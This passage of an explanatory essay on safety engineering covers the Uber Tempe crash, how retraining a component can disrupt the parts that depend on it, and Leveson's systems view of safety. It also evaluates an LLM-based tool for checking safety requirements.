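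Some of these requirements would have achieved little alone. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay began. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking at once, with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph. With the limit Uber adopted later, four times as high, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. A requirement to brake immediately would therefore have conflicted with the existing requirement to brake smoothly, and Uber had to change both.

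Uber reported that removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms. But Uber had also reduced its top test speed to 25 mph, so the result does not show that removing the delay would have been harmless at 45 mph.

The worst gap was between the software and the operator. Uber relied on the operator to handle the hardest emergencies, but designed the system so that it did not warn them until it was too late to act. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and rarely checked the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone.

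### How a change in one part affects the others

Parts that work together when a car goes on sale may stop doing so after an update. Suppose a detector measures the distance to other vehicles with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and the errors are independent from one picture to the next. A tracker averages the measurements from ten pictures, which reduces the error to about 0.16 metres. The supplier then retrains the detector, and in the supplier's tests the typical error per picture falls by 20%, to 0.4 metres.

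The new errors may not be independent, however. If the retrained detector misjudges the size of certain vans, it will make a similar error in every picture of the same van. The typical error of the average is

*σ* √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

where *σ* is the typical error in one picture, *n* is the number of pictures and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the tracker's error is 0.30 metres, almost twice what it was with the old detector. Nobody has touched the tracker, and its code does exactly what its developers intended.

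Retraining one part can also make a threshold in another part unsuitable. If the planner ignores detections with a confidence below 0.8, and the retrained detector now scores the same correct detections at only 0.75, the car stops reacting to objects it used to avoid.

The tracker's developers assumed that the detector's errors were independent, so they should have made this a requirement on the detector, for example that the correlation between errors must stay below 0.1. The retrained detector would then have failed its supplier's own test. Developers can only write such requirements for assumptions they know they are making, so the manufacturer also has to retest the tracker and planner after each retraining.

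### What engineers report

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same interviews as the 2023 study of data and labels, but focused on requirements. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in all seven group interviews, and 90% of participants discussed it. Participants could often work out roughly how accurate a perception system had to be, but not what this meant for the data or labels. One said that things easily got lost in the many translations between teams. Another found it most useful to negotiate directly with whoever would use the output.

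Traceability came up in four interviews. One participant explained that when the finished function misses a target, it is hard to find the module responsible, and that a module may work alone but behave strangely when combined with another. One participant, discussing the effects of change, warned that small inaccuracies in a system with machine learning can lead to "complete degradation of the entire system". Habibullah and colleagues quote no other interviewee on this point, so the study shows that engineers worry about such effects but not how often they happen.

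Saeeda and Abraham studied change more directly, interviewing 13 practitioners and 3 researchers from 13 companies and 3 research institutes for about an hour each. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that someone will have to sort out later.

They describe several ways this debt builds up. One is the lag between documents and retrained models, which they call semantic drift. Updates also arrive faster than engineers can test them, so checks pile up. A new camera or radar with a different range or resolution requires engineers to recalibrate the model that combines the sensors, and firms may put this off. One machine-learning engineer said that a new version may be worse in some respect if "it is justified by an improvement somewhere else". This policy is reasonable for a detector in isolation but dangerous if another part depends on the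 ability that got worse.

The evidence for some of these links is thin. On recalibration, for example, the interviewee whom Saeeda and Abraham quote says only that cars are getting new kinds of sensors, and the researchers seem to have inferred for themselves that this leads to postponed work. Even so, their suggestion that firms keep a register of overdue checks is sensible, because the manufacturer could at least use it to see which combinations of parts nobody has tested since the last update.

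### Leveson's argument

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that such problems are a reason to stop treating safety as a matter of reliable parts. Her argument in *Engineering a Safer World* runs roughly as follows:

1. A part is reliable if it meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Engineers can assess this for the part by itself.
2. An accident can happen even though every part meets its requirements.
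3. Whether a part's behaviour is safe depends on the other parts and on the surroundings, so safety is a property of the whole product.
4. Making the parts more reliable does not remove dangerous interactions between them.
5. Reliable parts are therefore not enough for safety, and engineers have to control hazards at the level of the whole.

Her main evidence that accidents can happen without any part failing is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software treated them that way and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so the craft would still have crashed with better legs or more dependable software of the same design.

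*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the claim that safety depends on context by comparing firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. A less dramatic example is a lane detector that works perfectly in a car but misplaces the lines in a delivery van.

Leveson also claims that reliability is not necessary for safety, because engineers can design a product so that failures leave it in a safe state. This is true of many parts. For example, a train may be safe even if its engine is unreliable. But the mechanism that makes the product safe after a failure, such as the train's brakes, still has to work.

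The argument is convincing against a manufacturer that only asks each supplier for a low failure rate. Low failure rates for Uber's brakes, radars and computers would not have saved the woman in Tempe. But the argument does not show that safety requirements on parts are useless, because they can cover more than reliability.

### Can interactions have requirements of their own?

Engineers who allocate requirements to parts can reply that they only need to add requirements for the interactions between parts. The Mars lander's software could have had a requirement to ignore signals from the legs until the legs had finished unfolding. The Volvo's brake module could have had a rule for choosing between two commands. When an interaction belongs to no single part, as with the total delay from camera to planner, the manufacturer can keep responsibility for the requirement and give each supplier a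 share of it.

Leveson would probably accept much of this. In *Engineering a Safer World* she writes that safety depends on constraints on the behaviour of the parts, including their potential interactions. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can find the interactions that matter, and the reply has to assume quite a lot:

- Somebody can identify the dangerous interactions in advance. A product with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three, and each may interact differently in rain, at night or after a failure.
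- Somebody has the authority to impose a requirement on every part involved. A car manufacturer usually does, but nobody in the truck convoy does.
- The parts keep behaving in the way that the requirements assume. Retraining can change this without anyone noticing.
- The requirements on the parts and their interactions, together with true assumptions about the world, are enough to imply the requirement on the whole.

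DNV's *reductionism vs systems approach* describes the systems approach as having concepts that are in principle enough to explain and predict the behaviour of any engineered system. This is optimistic about prediction. In practice, nobody can state in advance how a learned component such as a detector will respond to every picture.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) makes a more modest and more defensible claim that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but can prevent whole classes of accidents by thoroughly analyzing its hazards. In Tempe, the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. Nobody had to foresee that sequence, because a requirement that some part of the system must brake hard whenever the car is about to hit something would have covered her case and many others. The reply therefore works best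 when the requirements on interactions are broad, and it cannot support a claim that the list is complete.

### Finding conflicts early

In a joint hazard analysis, the manufacturer and its suppliers look for these interactions. They might list every actuator, every part that can command it, and what happens when two commands arrive at once. Each supplier also explains how its part behaves outside its own domain.

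*Engineering a Safer World* describes an accident that shows why separate analyses are not enough. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Zeebrugge was not the ship's usual port, and its loading ramp could not reach the upper deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to show that they were open. Water then spread across a car deck that had no dividers. Different people had made the decisions about the ship, the harbour and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected one another's.

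The value of joint analysis depends on what the firms do with the results. Uber and Volvo had already recognised that their two systems would conflict over the brakes and the radar. They switched one system off, which removed the conflict but also the protection that system had provided. Firms therefore have to repeat the analysis after each fix and ask, in particular, what any removed function had been protecting against.

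Integration tests run the real parts together, so they can reveal conflicts that nobody thought of. The retrained detector's effect on the tracker would show up in a replay of ordinary recorded drives. But road tests can miss even conflicts that seem obvious afterwards. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. When an operator takes over in time, the test doesn't show what the software would have done next. Replaying those encounters in simulation, without the takeover, would have been a better test. For conflicts that somebody has already thought of, a bench test may be enough, such as sending two braking commands to the brake module at once.

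Checking the written requirements can start before any part exists. *Foundational Analysis of Safety Engineering Requirements (SAFER)* (Chemo, Mordecai and Reich, 2026) uses a large language model that reads a formal model of the product and assigns each requirement to a function, such as navigation or data transmission. The language model then looks for contradictions and duplicates within each function, and a count of the requirements shows which functions have too few.

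They tested the method on 110 safety requirements for a drone. It found 7 of 9 known contradictions (78%, just below their target of 80%) and raised one false alarm. With only nine cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The method found 3 of 8 duplicate pairs at first and 7 of 8 after they rewrote the instructions to the language model. The second figure probably overstates how well the method works, because they used the same eight pairs both times.

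The first result for duplicates was low because the language model had assigned some matching requirements to different functions, such as engine monitoring and data monitoring, and so never compared them. The method can miss contradictions for the same reason, particularly between requirements from different suppliers, which are especially likely to fall under different functions. Chemo and colleagues also note that the method compares requirements only in pairs. It would therefore miss the timing conflict, because no two of the limits of 50, 100 and 120 milliseconds contradict each other. A contract tool would find that conflict by adding up the delays, but only after engineers had written the limits as formulas.

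The check for missing requirements is even cruder. It counts a function as complete if it has at least three requirements about behaviour and one about probability, and it found five of the drone's nine functions incomplete. This is a quick way to find neglected functions, but it doesn't assess whether the requirements are adequate, and Chemo and colleagues strongly advise that a person review the results. Uber's emergency braking could have passed easily, with its limits on force and smoothness, its one-second delay and a target for false alarms, even though none of these required the car to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.
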